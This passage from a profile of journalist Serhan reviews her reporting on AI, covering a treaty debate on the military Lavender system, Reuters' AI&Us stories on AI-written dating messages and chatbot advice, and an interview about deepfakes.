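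Serhan raised the obvious objection to any treaty, that governments have little reason to restrict their own militaries. Alexi Drew, a technology adviser at the Red Cross, answered, "We've done it before," and pointed to the treaties on disarmament, landmines and cluster munitions. These examples are only partly encouraging. The United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty. A ban on mines is also easier to verify, because inspectors can count mines in a warehouse but would struggle to find out how long an officer looked at a screen.

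The article relies on interviews, as Serhan's work at The Atlantic did, and its sources on the law and the Israeli side are well chosen. It quotes no Palestinians, although they are the people Lavender rates.

### AI at Reuters

At Reuters, Serhan's subject changed from AI in war to AI in private life. The agency's AI&Us series is about how people use the technology. In October 2025 it included *Perfection without the connection* (Richter, 2025), about people who get AI to write their dating messages. Hani Richter described a 35-year-old man in Miami who did not know how to start a conversation with a woman he had matched with. He gave screenshots of her profile to an app called Rizz, which wrote an opening line. The reporting is Richter's, but Serhan may have edited the piece, since her job includes overseeing a series on AI.

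A month later Reuters published a feature on people who ask chatbots for guidance on major decisions, such as whether to divorce or move. The Vietnamese outlet Tuoi Tre News reprinted it as *The rise of the AI gut check* (2025). It opens with Katie Moran, a 33-year-old from New Jersey who ended her relationship after discussing it with ChatGPT for a week. She said the chatbot had made her "have a conversation with myself that I was avoiding." By her account she used it to think, whereas Abraham's sources described deference. It is uncertain who wrote the feature, so it should not be counted as Serhan's own reporting.

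It is also unclear whether AI&Us is still running. None of the thirty posts Serhan published on Bluesky between November 6, 2025 and mid-June 2026 promotes it, though she regularly promoted the other series. That suggests AI&Us had at least become less frequent, but she may not have posted about every instalment.

AI has also come up in the Culture Current interviews. When Serhan promoted the Lynsey Addario interview in November 2025, she listed motherhood, the risks of truth-telling and AI's impact among its subjects. An April 2026 interview dealt with AI more directly. Yalda Hakim, a Sky News broadcaster who had been the target of a viral AI deepfake, called the experience "a taster of a world that we will have to deal with." Serhan did not name the interviewer in her post, so a colleague may have spoken to Hakim.
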